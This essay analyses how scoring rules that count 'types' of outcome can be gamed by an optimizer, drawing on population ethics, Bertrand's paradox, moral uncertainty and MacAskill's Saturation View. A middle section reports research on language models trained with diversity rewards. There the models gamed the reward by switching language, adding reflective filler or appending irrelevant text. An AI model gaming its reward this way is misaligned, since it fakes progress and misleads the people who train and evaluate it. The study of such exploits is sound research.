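When people or programs decide which outcomes count as the same type, an optimizer may need fewer resources to influence them than to produce anything. Imagine that a planner has 100 units of resource and one type of outcome with a yield of 1, so the score is 10. If the planner could persuade the judges to count that type as four, it would need only 25 units to get the same score. It could therefore use up to 75 units on persuasion without lowering its score. If persuasion took fewer than 75 units, the score as written would rise while the amount of good fell.

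Some methods of persuasion are clearly corrupt, like bribing a committee or editing the program that sorts outcomes. Others are hard to tell apart from education. Wine tasters learn to notice differences that most drinkers miss, and people who spend years among the colour variants might likewise sincerely come to find them very different. This change in their judgement would help the optimizer, even though no one had lied.

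A possible safeguard is to use the existing list to score any plan that would change it. Spending 75 units on persuasion would then look like a waste, because the remaining 25 would count as a single type and score only 5. This removes the incentive to lobby for new distinctions, but also the reward for discovering a real one, since the first sculptor's work would count as more of something already on the list until someone revised the list. Whoever revises it would need to have nothing to gain from the result, and the optimizer would still have to avoid influencing them.

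### Rewarding language models for variety

AI developers have run small experiments with several of these boundaries. In reinforcement learning, a language model writes several responses to the same prompt, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Models trained this way often converge on a few answers, so researchers have begun to reward responses for differing from each other, which requires a rule for when two responses count as the same.

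These rewards are close to the curves for music and mathematics. *Rewarding the Rare* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) weights each correct solution by 1/f^α, where f is the number of attempts in the group that use the same strategy. Together, the f attempts carry a weight of f^(1−α), the power curve with exponent 1 − α. At α = 0, repetition makes no difference, and at α = 1 each strategy counts once however often it appears, much as Unification treats identical experiences. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (Song, Kempe and Munos, 2025) gives a bonus of 1/√n the nth time the model produces an answer. After an answer has appeared 100 times, its bonuses total about 18.6, compared with 100 if each appearance had earned the full bonus.

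The clearest case of gaming comes from a crude test of difference. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) multiplied a quality score by a diversity score. In one version, the diversity score was the share of a response's four-word sequences that appeared in none of the other responses. On competition mathematics, the model often exploited this by writing in another language or reflecting on the problem's difficulty, which produced new word sequences without changing the mathematics. In one example, it gave its final answer and then discussed which parts had been tough, what it had learned and how it would rate the problem.

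Li and colleagues don't report how often this happened, but it lowered the model's accuracy. Across four competitions, the model solved 22.5 per cent of problems on a single attempt, compared with 23.4 per cent when it had no reward for variety. The same measure of diversity did much less harm on general writing tasks, where quality was about as high as with the better measure they went on to use, but the responses differed less in meaning.

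The better measure was a classifier, a program trained to recognise when two responses mean the same thing. It learned from people's judgements of pairs of responses for general writing, and from a larger language model's judgements for mathematics. Trained with the classifier, the model solved 26.9 per cent of the competition problems on a single attempt. It solved 61.0 per cent at least once in 128 attempts, up from 53.4 per cent with ordinary training. On a test of variety in general writing, ordinary training had cut an 8-billion-parameter model's number of distinct answers from 5.28 to 2.08, and training with the classifier raised it to 5.49. Variety and quality rose together, which suggests that much of the gain was real.

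Li and colleagues don't report any gaming of the classifier, or any test designed to find it. The classifier agreed with people on 78 per cent of general-writing pairs it hadn't seen, but those pairs came from a fixed set of responses. Training searches for responses with high rewards, so it may turn up the classifier's mistakes much more often than an ordinary sample would.

In one example from Li and colleagues, a user asks for a single website to buy a leather wallet and adds that there is no need to explain the thought process. Before the new training, a 70-billion-parameter model answers "Amazon" four times out of four. Afterwards it suggests Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again, each with a long explanation that the user had said it didn't need to give. Li and colleagues regard the two Bellroy answers as meaningfully distinct because the reasons differ, but to a user who wanted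 only a name, they are the same answer. The explanations may have helped the model earn its reward for variety, or the quality score may have favoured longer responses, and the example can't show which.

Grouping by final answer avoids much of this vagueness in mathematics, because a program can check whether two answers are equivalent. Song and colleagues group outcomes this way. To guard against what they call bonus hacking, they exclude the final answer when they update the model, so the bonus can change only the reasoning that leads to it. Otherwise, a model could presumably learn to keep the same reasoning and write a different number at the end.

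Their results show the effect of a narrow definition of difference. One version of the method penalizes repeated answers within a batch of eight attempts. It raised the number of distinct answers per batch from 4.8 to 5.4 on problems the model had not yet solved, but the number stayed at about 2.3 on problems it had solved. A problem with one correct answer can have many wrong ones, so variety is useful mostly as a way of searching. When Song and colleagues used the simple bonus for rare answers, the model solved more problems during training but didn't consistently do better on new ones. They suspect that going back to wrong answers caused this. They also describe how a model might satisfy either kind of reward without exploring, for instance by cycling through the same eight answers in every round. They offer these as illustrations and don't measure how often they occur.

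This scheme counts two different proofs with the same final answer as one. Hu and colleagues instead use a larger model from the same family to group solutions by strategy. For the equation x² − 5x + 6 = 0, it should group two solutions that use the quadratic formula together, even if one includes more steps, and put a solution by factoring in a separate group. A 7-billion-parameter model trained using these groups scored 0.160 on a summary measure of success across 1 to 64 attempts at problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The score was 0.116 after ordinary training and 0.131 before either kind of training.

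Hu and colleagues also tested the model without relying on the judge. They collected human solutions to 20 hard problems, merged those that shared a core idea, and looked for each idea among 32 attempts by the model. The trained model covered more human strategies than the original on four problems and the same number on the other sixteen. On one geometry problem, it found all five strategies, while the original found two. This is decent evidence that the model did more than exploit the judge's errors, though twenty problems is a small sample. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may group some solutions wrongly, but they don't report measuring whether training made the model better at causing such errors.

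The two teams also put the boundary in different places. Li and colleagues' labeling instructions treat two mathematical solutions as different if they share a general approach but differ meaningfully in crucial intermediate steps. Under Hu and colleagues' instructions, differences limited to sub-steps don't make a new group. Two proofs by induction with different key steps could therefore be two types in the first experiment and one type in the second, and training with the first scheme would encourage a model to produce both.

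Most defences in this field reward variety only when the response is also good. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) describes a method that gives the diversity reward only to correct solutions and caps it. Requiring correctness may not be enough by itself. In *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) found that when they checked only the final answer, the model learned to answer correctly and then add irrelevant text, which made its responses seem more varied. They switched to a reward model, which estimates a response's quality, for reasoning tasks as well.

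*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) combines several of these defences. A response earns credit for being different only if its quality passes a threshold, which the method sets for each prompt from the original model's responses. The method also penalises excessive length, switching language and formatting tricks. The title comes from a test in which researchers asked the model a hundred times to name a shade of blue. It named 40 different shades, compared with about 18 before training.

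That list suits anyone who wanted names of blues, but it would be a poor result for someone who wanted forty different colours. No quality threshold would reveal the problem, because all forty answers are correct. The same is true of the hundred background colours, because each variant is 99 per cent as good as the best experience and would pass any reasonable test of quality.

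## Weighting types by size instead of counting them

The hundred background colours crowded out ten truly different experiences because each colour had a whole curve to itself. One defence is to make the parts of a type share what the whole had. We give each type a size mᵢ, require that sizes add up when types merge, and let the value of an outcome be

V = m₁f(y₁/m₁) + m₂f(y₂/m₂) + … + mₙf(yₙ/mₙ).

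By analogy, if mᵢ is a country's population and yᵢ its national income, then yᵢ/mᵢ is income per person, f(yᵢ/mᵢ) is the benefit to one person, and mᵢf(yᵢ/mᵢ) is the benefit to the whole country. If the country splits into two equally rich halves, income per person stays the same in both, so the total benefit doesn't change.

### What a split does to the score and the budget

Suppose we divide a type of size m and amount y into parts of sizes m′ and m″, and split the amount in the same proportion. Each part still has y/m units of good per unit of size, so for any f, the parts are together worth m′f(y/m) + m″f(y/m), which equals the undivided type's value, mf(y/m).

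Splitting a type also leaves the best plan unchanged. The marginal value of spending on type i is now aᵢf′(aᵢxᵢ/mᵢ), because the mᵢ in front of the curve cancels the one inside it, so it depends only on the yield and the spending per unit of size. If music is split into two halves with the same yield, each half therefore gets the same spending per unit of size as music did, and together they get what music got. With square roots, yields of 4 and 1, and a budget of 100, music gets 80 units whether it is one type of size 1 or nine types of size 1/9.

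The colours also lose their advantage. If the hundred variants have a combined size of 1, and each of the ten different experiences has size 1, then spending one unit on each variant scores 9.95, down from 99.5 when every colour counted as a full type. In the best plan, about 83 per cent of the budget goes to the ten different experiences, instead of 4.8 per cent.

Weighting by size is consistent with the proof that only a plain sum gives the same total however the list is redrawn, because the new rule keeps the total the same only when a type is split evenly. If a world has 100 units of music, all of them songs, then music as a single type of size 1 is worth 10 under the square root. If songs and instrumental pieces are instead separate types of size 1/2, the same music is worth about 7.1, because half of the original type is empty. The single type hid that gap, as a national average can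 hide a poor region. The two halves can also differ in yield. If instrumental pieces yield only 2, the best plan gives 50 units to songs, 25 to instrumental pieces and 25 to mathematics, so the total for music drops from 80 to 75.

This sensitivity is welcome when the difference between the parts matters, but when it doesn't, the planner spends resources on pointless variety. A world that repeats the best experience 100 times in one colour scores only 1 if that colour has size 1/100, while a world that uses all hundred colours scores 9.95. The colours no longer take resources from other kinds of good, but the planner still has a reason to produce all of them.

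The problem gets worse as types get finer. Under the square root, a type of size m with y units of good is worth √(my), which shrinks to zero as m does. If possible experiences form a continuous range, any exact experience has size zero, and a world with finitely many of them would have no value. The division into types therefore has to stop at some point, or each experience has to count towards its neighbours as well, as it does in Forethought's approach.

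### Weights in front of the curve

Another method leaves the amounts alone and puts a weight in front of each curve, so that value is the sum of wᵢf(yᵢ). For most curves, splitting a type in two and giving each part half the weight then changes the total amount the parts receive.

For the power curves, spending on a type is proportional to (wᵢaᵢᵖ)^(1/(1−p)). Splitting a type into two parts with half the weight each multiplies this quantity by 2^(−1/(1−p)) for each part, so the two parts together have 2^(−p/(1−p)) times the original. This factor is one half for the square root, 1 for the logarithm, and about 1.41 for p = −1. The table shows music's share of the budget when music is split into nine equal parts and mathematics is unchanged.

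| Rule for the parts | p = −1 | Logarithm | Square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music undivided | 33% | 50% | 80% |
| Nine parts, full weight each | 82% | 90% | 97% |
| Nine parts, a ninth of the weight each | 60% | 50% | 31% |
| Nine parts, a ninth of the size each | 33% | 50% | 80% |

Under the square root, a lobbyist for music would now want the list to treat music as one type and divide mathematics as finely as possible, the reverse of the best strategy when every type counts equally. With p = −1, the lobbyist would still benefit from splitting music into more types.

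The logarithm is the only curve in this family for which splitting a type leaves the best plan unchanged, but the split still changes the score. A hundred units of music with weight 1 are worth ln 100, or about 4.61. If the music is split into two halves, each with weight 1/2 and 50 units, the total is about 3.91. Dividing each amount by its type's weight before taking the logarithm removes the difference.

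The other power curves can also work with outside weights, provided that the parts' weights don't simply add up to the original weight. Since mf(y/m) equals m^(1−p) times f(y), a part half the size needs a weight of 2^(−(1−p)) times the original. For the square root, two halves would each need about 71 per cent of the original weight.

### Sizes in place of types

Although the logarithm is stable, the best plan under it gives each type a share of the budget equal to its share of the total size, regardless of yields. A planner can therefore still justify any division of the budget, by choosing the sizes instead of how many types to list.

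With other power curves, yields affect the result, but sizes matter just as much. Doubling the size of music always doubles what it receives relative to mathematics. With square roots and yields of 4 for music and 1 for mathematics, making mathematics four times as large as music turns the 80/20 split into an even one.

For curves like ln(1 + y), the unit of size matters too, because doubling every size has the same effect on the shares as halving the budget. If the sizes are large enough, all the money goes to music.

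Still, weighting types by size is better than counting them. Counting every entry equally also assigns sizes, but implicitly, and those sizes change whenever someone adds a subdivision. Once people agree on the sizes of music and mathematics, whether musicians count opera as one kind or six doesn't affect the weight of mathematics. New discoveries remain awkward, because a newly discovered kind, such as sculpture, must either take its size from existing kinds or increase the total.

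Forethought also gives types a measure, meaning an assignment of sizes that add up, and integrates value over it. A separate "cap density" sets the most value each point can contribute, though MacAskill notes that this could be built into the measure. The theory's results depend heavily on these quantities. For instance, he wants to prevent huge numbers of barely good lives from outweighing better ones, and one way is to assign a small size to the region of types that barely good lives can reach. With the curve y/(1 + y), a region of size 0.1 can never contribute more than 0.1, however many lives it contains.

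MacAskill acknowledges that he chose this structure partly for its results, and he leaves open whether some independent notion could justify it. Choosing sizes for their results is a reasonable way to build a theory, but the sizes then cannot also be evidence for those results. If someone thinks that barely good lives form a large and varied region, the formula gives her no reason to change her mind.

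### Equal sizes for equal possibilities

If nobody knows of a reason to make one possibility larger than another, perhaps all possibilities should have the same size. Probability theory has a similar rule, the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to cases when there is no reason to favour any of them. Norton points out in *Problems for Probability* that a die's probabilities are unambiguous because of its physical design. Types of outcome have no such design, so the principle's success with dice doesn't show that it is safe for them.

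The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand showed in 1889 that the principle can give conflicting answers when the possibilities form a continuous range. He asked how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than a side of an equilateral triangle drawn inside the circle with its corners on the edge. If we pick the chord's two endpoints at random on the edge, the probability is 1/3. If we pick a random radius, and then a random point on it for the chord to cross at a right angle, it is 1/2. If we pick the chord's midpoint at random from the disc, it is 1/4.

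All three methods treat equal possibilities equally, but each measures possibilities by a different quantity. If each chord were a type of outcome, a planner who used the logarithm would give long chords 33, 50 or 25 per cent of the budget, depending on the method.

Music has the same problem. Suppose that pieces range from 60 to 180 beats per minute, and we call a piece slow if it has fewer than 120. Slow pieces then cover half the range of tempos. But we could equally well describe each piece by the time between beats, which runs from a third of a second to one second. Slow pieces are those with more than half a second between beats, so they cover three-quarters of that range. The types are exactly the same either way, but under the logarithm, slow music gets half of the music budget if we measure size by tempo and three-quarters if we measure it by the time between beats.

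Gyenis and Rédei (2015), in *Defusing Bertrand's paradox*, interpret the chord problem as a proof that indifference can give different answers when we relabel the same events. In 1973, the physicist Edwin Jaynes made the best-known attempt to rescue a single answer. Bertrand's problem does not specify the circle's position or size, so Jaynes required an answer that stays the same when the circle moves or shrinks. This requirement leads to 1/2 for straws thrown onto the circle from far away, but to 1/4 for darts that mark the midpoints of chords. It therefore gives a single answer only after someone has described how the chords arise.

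Shackel argues that Jaynes's solution fails and that the paradox, still unresolved, refutes the principle of indifference as a general rule. Another suggestion is to choose the probabilities with the greatest entropy, which are roughly those that assume the least beyond what is known. In *Bertrand's Paradox and the Maximum Entropy Principle*, Shackel and Rowbottom (2019) find that this does no better with chords and creates a new paradox. In a later book, *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, Shackel proposes solving the paradox by restricting the cases to which indifference applies.

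That restriction may suit probability, because someone without a justified probability can sometimes decline to give one. A planner using the size-weighted rule can't decline to assign a size, because the formula needs a size for every type to produce a score.

### Shorter descriptions, larger sizes

Simplicity might give sizes a firmer basis. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff developed a theory of prediction that gives a hypothesis more weight if a shorter computer program can describe it. We could similarly give an experience whose shortest description has L bits a size of 2^(−L), so that each additional bit halves the size. For a broader type, such as music, we would add up the sizes of all the experiences in it, because a size based on the length of the word "music" wouldn't equal that total.

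Weighting types by size handles near-duplicates. It takes ten bits to specify one of 1,024 background colours, so each variant is about 1/1,024 the size of the description that leaves the colour open. Together, the variants are as large as that description. The million variants that twenty overlooked details can produce would each have about a millionth of the size, so the designers don't have to think of the details in advance. If no description is the beginning of another, the total size cannot exceed 1 even on an endless list, so total value also stays finite if the curve has a ceiling.

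But this weighting penalises complexity severely. If a steady hum takes 20 bits to describe and a particular melody takes 30, the hum's size is 1,024 times the melody's, and with logarithmic returns it gets 1,024 times the resources. Symphonies and friendships would take far more than 30 bits. There are many more possible melodies than hums, so melodies as a group may still do well, but no single melody would get much. It is hard to see why someone who wanted a rich world should start by favouring whatever is easiest to describe.

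The sizes also depend on the language used to describe the types. Suppose one language describes fugues in 5 bits and proofs in 15, and another does the reverse. With the logarithm, fugues get 99.9 per cent of the budget under the first language and 0.1 per cent under the second. The difference in lengths is limited, because adding a translation program turns any description in one general-purpose programming language into a description in another. The lengths therefore can't differ by more than the length of the translator. But even a 100-bit translator allows the sizes to differ by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

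People who use simplicity for prediction can tolerate an arbitrary choice of language, because enough observations will eventually outweigh a poor one. Nothing similar corrects the sizes that a language assigns to types. A planner who starts with a language that favours fugues will fill the world with fugues, and observing them there is no evidence that they deserved the space.

The rule is also hard to apply, because no program can find the shortest description of every object. Anyone using the rule would have to rely on an approximation such as a file compressor, and an optimizer could then search for experiences that happen to compress well with it.

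### How many moral theories are on the list

Someone unsure which moral theory is true also has a list, with a credence for each theory. On the view known as My Favourite Theory, she should follow the theory she has most credence in. Suppose she has a credence of 0.9 in prioritarianism and 0.1 in utilitarianism, but doesn't know how sharply the prioritarian curve should bend. If she counts ten possible curves as separate theories and divides the 0.9 evenly among them, each gets 0.09, and utilitarianism becomes her favourite.

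MacAskill proposed an example of this kind as an objection to a principle for individuating theories, which Gustafsson and Torpman suggested in 2014 and Gustafsson restates in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* (2022). On this principle, a person should count two theories as versions of the same one only if she is certain she will never face a choice on which they disagree. The ten curves may disagree someday, so they count as separate theories, and utilitarianism prevails even in a choice where all ten recommend the opposite.

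Gustafsson thinks the objection fails. If the objector believes the ten versions belong together, then there is a right way to group theories, and My Favourite Theory can use it. If the objector instead believes that people should do whatever is most likely to be right, that view is open to value pumps, in which a series of choices leaves someone back where they started but worse off. He adds that a theory with an arbitrary element, such as the exact bend of a curve, may deserve less influence. The first reply is a fair defence, but it shows only that the view could use a correct grouping if somebody had one. Gustafsson himself rejects My Favourite Theory because, as a person's credences change, it can lead her to follow a plan with a lower expected value according to every theory she takes seriously.

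Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, give every theory some influence. They treat the theories like parties to a negotiation and choose the option that maximizes the product of (uᵢ − dᵢ)^pᵢ across theories. Here uᵢ is how good the option is according to theory i, dᵢ is the value theory i gives to a fallback called the disagreement point, and pᵢ is the person's credence in theory i. Since x^α times x^β is x^(α+β), dividing a credence among exact copies of a theory doesn't change the product.

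The logarithm of this product is the sum of pᵢ ln(uᵢ − dᵢ), in which each credence multiplies a logarithm. For exact copies, any curve would be stable, because both copies assign the same value to each option and nothing gets divided between them. The logarithm matters when the variants value different things. The earlier planner has a credence of 0.6 that only music matters and 0.4 that only mathematics does. If the fallback is nothing, the bargaining rule gives her the same 60/40 split as the logarithm. If she then divides the 0.6 equally between a theory that values only songs and one that values only instrumental pieces, each gets 30 per cent and mathematics still gets 40. With square roots, the same division would reduce music's share from 69 to 53 per cent.

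Greaves and Cotton-Barratt assume that every theory ranks gambles by their expected value and that the person can choose lotteries over her options. They also need a disagreement point, which is the outcome if bargaining fails. Because theories don't actually bargain, no fact determines what that outcome would be. It could be the worst available result according to each theory, the result of doing nothing, or a lottery in which the person follows each theory with a probability equal to her credence in it.

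When two theories disagree about two options and the fallback is the worst available result for each, the solution is a lottery whose probabilities match the person's credences, just as the planner with a logarithm matches the sizes of the types. This changes when a good compromise is available. In one of their examples, each theory gives its favourite option a value of 1 and its rival's favourite a value of 0, and both give a third option 0.7. The formula selects the third option with certainty whenever the credence in either theory is between 0.3 and 0.7, so changes in credence within that range have no effect.

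In the 2019 draft of *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged their approach inferior to at least one version of maximizing expected value across theories, but the published abstract calls it an open question which is better. Their rule doesn't require comparing units of value between theories, but it does require credences. The arguments for each theory provide at least some basis for those credences, whereas no one has offered any basis for the relative sizes of music and mathematics.

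### Near-copies in preference data

Developers of language models often train them on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and an algorithm uses their choices to learn a reward function, which scores answers. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) ask what happens to the scores when the data contains near-copies of an answer.

The standard algorithm ranks answers by their average win rate. Suppose people prefer answer A to B 60 per cent of the time, A to C 60 per cent and B to C 75 per cent. A's average win rate is 60 per cent and B's is 57.5 per cent, so A ranks first. If the data also contains a copy of C, B's win rate against C counts twice. B's average rises to about 63 per cent while A's stays at 60, so B now ranks first even though nobody's preferences have changed.

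Procaccia and colleagues prove that the standard algorithm is not robust to near-copies, and they propose weights that fix this. Each answer's weight is the share of all possible answers that lie closer to it than to any other answer in the data. In their illustration, the possible answers fill a square and the data contains three of the corners, with weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. They then add a near-copy of a corner that has weight 0.375. The pair's combined weight is about 0.42, and the other two corners' weights fall only slightly. But the near-copy gets 0.395 and the original only 0.025, because the near-copy lies between the original and most of the square.

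With these weights, adding an answer changes the learned scores by an arbitrarily small amount if it is close enough to an existing answer. How close it must be depends on the answers already in the data. The proof assumes that each person gives similar scores to answers that are close together, and that the data contains the true win rate for every pair. Real data sets may be far from meeting the second assumption, since a newly generated answer often appears in only one comparison. Procaccia and colleagues suggest grouping similar answers first, but that would bring back the problem of deciding where one group ends and another begins.

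They also ran a small experiment in which a language model wrote descriptions of Paris and simulated three kinds of reader, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Under the standard algorithm, descriptions about romance had the highest average score until near-copies were added to the data, which put art first. With the new weights, adding near-copies hardly changed the averages. Procaccia and colleagues say the experiment doesn't show how common near-copies are in practice.

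Their weights still depend on how one measures the space of answers. In the experiment, a program converted each description into a long list of numbers, and the space was a cube with one dimension per number. Procaccia and colleagues report similar results for other choices of the space. But much of the cube may correspond to nothing anyone would write, and an odd answer on the edge of an empty region can get a large weight because it has no neighbours. A different program could also stretch one region and shrink another, much as measuring the time between beats instead of tempo made slow music take up more of the space.

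## Replacing sharp types with degrees of similarity

Procaccia and colleagues used distances between answers to set weights, but distances can also replace the list of types. Suppose each experience counts fully towards its own type, partly towards slightly different types, and not at all towards very different ones. Nobody then has to decide whether two experiences belong to the same type, because the rule depends only on how far apart they are.

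The Saturation View, which MacAskill developed with the philosopher Christian Tarsney, works this way. An earlier version discounted experiences according to their similarity, but MacAskill thought it had serious problems. He presents the April 2026 draft as a first attempt. When Forethought replied to critics a couple of weeks later, his joint paper with Tarsney was still in preparation.

### How a world gets its score

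The theory starts with a landscape in which each point is a possible type of experience. Features such as emotional tone, complexity, the senses involved and perhaps duration determine an experience's position. A similarity metric d gives the distance between any two points, and a measure μ gives the sizes of regions.

Forethought compares the landscape to a colour wheel under an array of lamps. Each good experience has a point on the wheel and sends current to the lamps above and near that point. Each extra unit of current brightens a point by less than the one before, and the point's brightness approaches a maximum but never reaches it. The best world lights the wheel most fully.

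The calculation has three steps. The first finds the intensity at each point s, which is the welfare that reaches it from all the good experiences in the world:

I(s) = u₁κ(d(t₁, s)/R(u₁)) + … + uₙκ(d(tₙ, s)/R(uₙ))

Here tᵢ is the type of experience i and uᵢ is its welfare. R is the experience's reach, the distance at which its contribution stops. The falloff function κ equals 1 at the experience's own point, never increases with distance, and is 0 at distance R and beyond.

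The second step applies a saturation function φ, which is concave, starts at 0 and approaches 1. The third multiplies the result at each point by a cap density C(s), the most value that the point can contribute, and adds up over the landscape. Bad experiences get the same treatment separately, and the theory subtracts their total:

V = ∫ C(s)φ(I⁺(s)) dμ(s) − ∫ C(s)φ(I⁻(s)) dμ(s)

I⁺ is the intensity from good experiences and I⁻ is the intensity from bad ones. The caps must add up to a finite total, so there is a limit to how good or bad a world can be. Each type's cap must also be below that total by at least a fixed amount, so no monoculture can get close to the maximum.

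The formula doesn't use the names of types. If someone divides music into songs and instrumental pieces, the distances between points don't change, so the score stays the same. This is consistent with the proof that only a plain sum gives the same score under every split, because that proof covers rules whose only input is the amount of each type.

### The nine-cell model

Forethought illustrates the theory with a three-by-three grid. The eight outer cells are types of experience with a welfare of at least 0.01, or at most −0.01. The central cell is for fainter experiences, which count only towards that cell. An outer experience divides its welfare equally between its own cell and every cell that touches it, including diagonally. A corner type therefore divides its welfare between four cells, and an edge type between six. Every cell has a cap of 1, and the saturation function is x/(1 + x).

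In MacAskill's example, a world has two red experiences with welfare 3 and 5, a purple one with 6 and a turquoise one with −4. Red is a corner type, so its total welfare of 8 is divided equally among four cells, adding 2 to each. Purple is the edge type beside it, so its 6 is divided among six cells, including red's four, adding 1 to each. The four shared cells have an intensity of 3 and count as 0.75 each, while the other two have an intensity of 1 and count as 0.5 each, for a total of 4. Turquoise is another corner type, so its suffering is divided among four cells at 1 unit each, which subtracts 2 from the total and leaves the world with a value of 2.

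A monoculture of good experiences can light at most six cells, so its value stays below 6 however many copies it contains. A varied world can light all nine and approach 9. With 100 units of welfare, the scores are:

| World | Value |
|---|---|
| One corner type | 3.85 |
| One edge type | 5.66 |
| All eight outer types, equally | 8.18 |
| Two opposite edge types, equally | 8.19 |

The last row is a problem if we take the grid literally. Two types at opposite edges reach every cell between them, so a world with copies of only two experiences scores slightly higher than one with eight types. MacAskill warns that the grid misrepresents reach in this respect, and says a realistic version would need at least trillions of trillions of cells.

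### Near-duplicates on a circle

A one-dimensional landscape shows more clearly what happens to near-duplicates. Let the possible types form a circle of length 1, with a cap density of 1 everywhere and the same saturation function. Each experience contributes its full welfare to every point in a stretch of length 0.01 centred on its own type. (In the grid an experience divides its welfare among the cells it reaches, but the full theory doesn't require this.)

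If a world has 1,000 units of welfare, all from one type, the intensity is 1,000 over a stretch of 0.01 and zero elsewhere. The value is 0.01 × 1,000/1,001, or about 0.010. If the same welfare is spread evenly around the circle, each point receives 10 units and the value is 10/11, or about 0.91.

Now suppose the welfare comes equally from ten variants of one experience, spaced 0.0001 apart. They cover a stretch of 0.0109, and the value rises to about 0.0109, only 9 per cent more than for exact copies. A million variants within the same range would not raise the value further, because they would cover no more than that stretch.

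The change from a copy to a new type is also gradual. If two experiences each have a welfare of 1 and the second is an exact copy of the first, the second adds a third as much value as the first did. The value it adds grows steadily with the distance between their types, until at a distance of 0.01 it adds as much as the first.

A one-third discount is heavy for a single repetition, and MacAskill prefers a much straighter curve. He suggests x/(1 + x^k)^(1/k), which stays almost straight for longer as k rises. With k = 10, the curve is still within about one part in 10,000 of a straight line when it is halfway to its ceiling. The scale must also be large enough that two experiences stay far below the ceiling.

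Sharp types can't reproduce this gradual change. Suppose three experiences lie at 0, 0.006 and 0.012 on the circle. The first overlaps with the second, and the second with the third, but the first and third don't overlap. A partition must either put all three in one type, although the first and third have nothing in common, or separate at least one pair of neighbours. The metric represents all three relationships.

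A reader of *The Reified Referent*, an essay critical of the Saturation View, gives another reason to want a gradual change. The reader is drawn to a view close to Unification, but finds it strange that changing a different pixel in each of a hundred copies should turn one experience into a hundred. The reader suggests that trivial changes might add a trivial amount of moral weight, and more substantial changes might add more. That leads to something like MacAskill's theory, although he values exact copies much more than this reader does.

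Ecologists face a similar problem when they count species, since ten kinds of beetle make a less varied forest than ten unrelated animals. Tom Leinster and Christina Cobbold proposed a family of diversity measures that allows for this. One version is 1 divided by the average similarity, on a scale from 0 to 1, between the species of two animals picked at random. Ten equally common species with nothing in common score 10, but if every two species are 99 per cent similar, they score about 1.01. Near-duplicates add very little, as on the circle. But this measure depends only on proportions, so a forest with twice as many of every animal scores the same, and a world of mild pleasures can score as high as one of great joys. A planner would have to combine it with a measure of total welfare, whereas MacAskill's formula accounts for diversity and total welfare together. Both approaches need someone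 to supply the similarities.

### If the metric exaggerates one difference

The circle gives the right result for near-duplicates only because the metric placed them close together. Suppose the ten variants differ only in the colour of an object in the background, and the metric exaggerates how much this matters:

| Distance between neighbouring variants | Value | Compared with exact copies |
|---|---|---|
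| 0.0001 | 0.0109 | 9% higher |
| 0.001 | 0.0189 | 90% higher |
| 0.01 | 0.0990 | almost 10 times as high |

When the variants are 0.01 apart, they no longer overlap, and they score as much as ten completely different experiences. A hundred background colours would cover the whole circle and score 0.91, the same as the most varied world possible. Even if changing the colours wasted nine-tenths of the welfare, the hundred variants would score 0.5, about five times as much as ten completely different experiences with no waste.

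The metric does make this kind of exploit harder. A list gives a full curve to every difference it recognises, but with the metric the designers can overlook a detail as long as its distance is small. If each of twenty overlooked details adds 0.0001 of distance along the circle, all their combinations span only 0.002 and raise the score of a monoculture by about 20 per cent. The designers still have to make sure that no easily produced difference counts for too much.

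If someone found such an error, MacAskill could say that the metric should change. Forethought suggests treating types, distances, sizes and reach as axiological notions, which serve to express judgements about value and need not describe anything independent of those judgements. The theory is supposed to reward only "variety worth having".

The Cosmos Institute objects that if a theorist fits the map and metric to his own intuitions, the function will deliver the results he wants. The objection is weaker against a theory meant to organise moral judgements, since theories of value usually start from intuitions. It is a serious problem for an optimizer, which needs distances for experiences nobody has yet imagined. People can correct the metric after seeing a bad result, but by then the optimizer may already have filled the world with background colours.

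### How fine the landscape should be

Reach determines how many different things the best world contains. On the circle, a hundred types spaced 0.01 apart, with 10 units of welfare each, light every point equally and score 0.91. Filling the gaps between them adds nothing to the score. If each experience lit a quarter of the circle, four types would be enough. If each lit only 0.0001 of it, it would take 10,000. Choosing the reach therefore has much the same effect as choosing the number of types on a list.

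A reader commenting on Forethought's newsletter raised a worry about copying a "master of all trades". The force of this worry therefore depends on how different two outcomes can be and still count as similar. If even quite different outcomes count as similar, one such life may cover everything important, but if the distinctions are extremely fine, collecting permutations adds value.

MacAskill chooses a fine grain because he thinks it would intuitively take trillions of trillions of different forms of life or experience to come close to the best possible world. Each form can therefore cover only a minute part of the landscape, and copying one rich life would leave nearly all of it uncovered. The fine grain also makes the theory behave more like total utilitarianism in small worlds. If each life covers so little, small populations will seldom overlap, and the values of populations that don't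 overlap add together.

But errors in the metric matter more when the grain is finer. If each experience on the circle covered only 0.0001, the ten variants spaced 0.0001 apart would no longer overlap and would score almost ten times as much as one type, even though the distances between them hadn't changed.

Trillions of trillions of types may also be less impressive than they sound. Twenty-four independent features with ten settings each are enough to produce that many. If six of these features were trivial, and a change in any of them took an experience beyond its old reach, an optimizer could place experiences in a million separate regions without changing anything important. We therefore can't judge from the number of regions whether the differences between them are worth having.

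Reach can depend on welfare as well as type. One critic worried that the theory would favour inequality, because if a billion people lead medium-good lives and nobody is a wealthy tycoon, it seems to recommend giving any extra resources to one person. Forethought replies that welfare isn't part of the type, so the extra resources would also have to meaningfully change what the person's life is like. MacAskill accepts that an unequal world can be better if it is more varied, but says inequality is never good when variety stays the same.

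That reply works if every experience of a given type has the same reach. It can fail if reach grows with welfare, which the theory allows. Suppose an experience with welfare u has a reach of 0.01u on the circle. Two experiences of distant types, each with a welfare of 2, are then worth about 0.0267 together. If their welfare levels are 1 and 3 instead, they are worth 0.0275. The unequal world is better because the more intense experience has more welfare at each point and a longer reach. Dividing each experience's welfare across its reach, as in the grid, would make the two worlds equally good. MacAskill mentions this option but doesn't adopt it.

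### Barely good experiences

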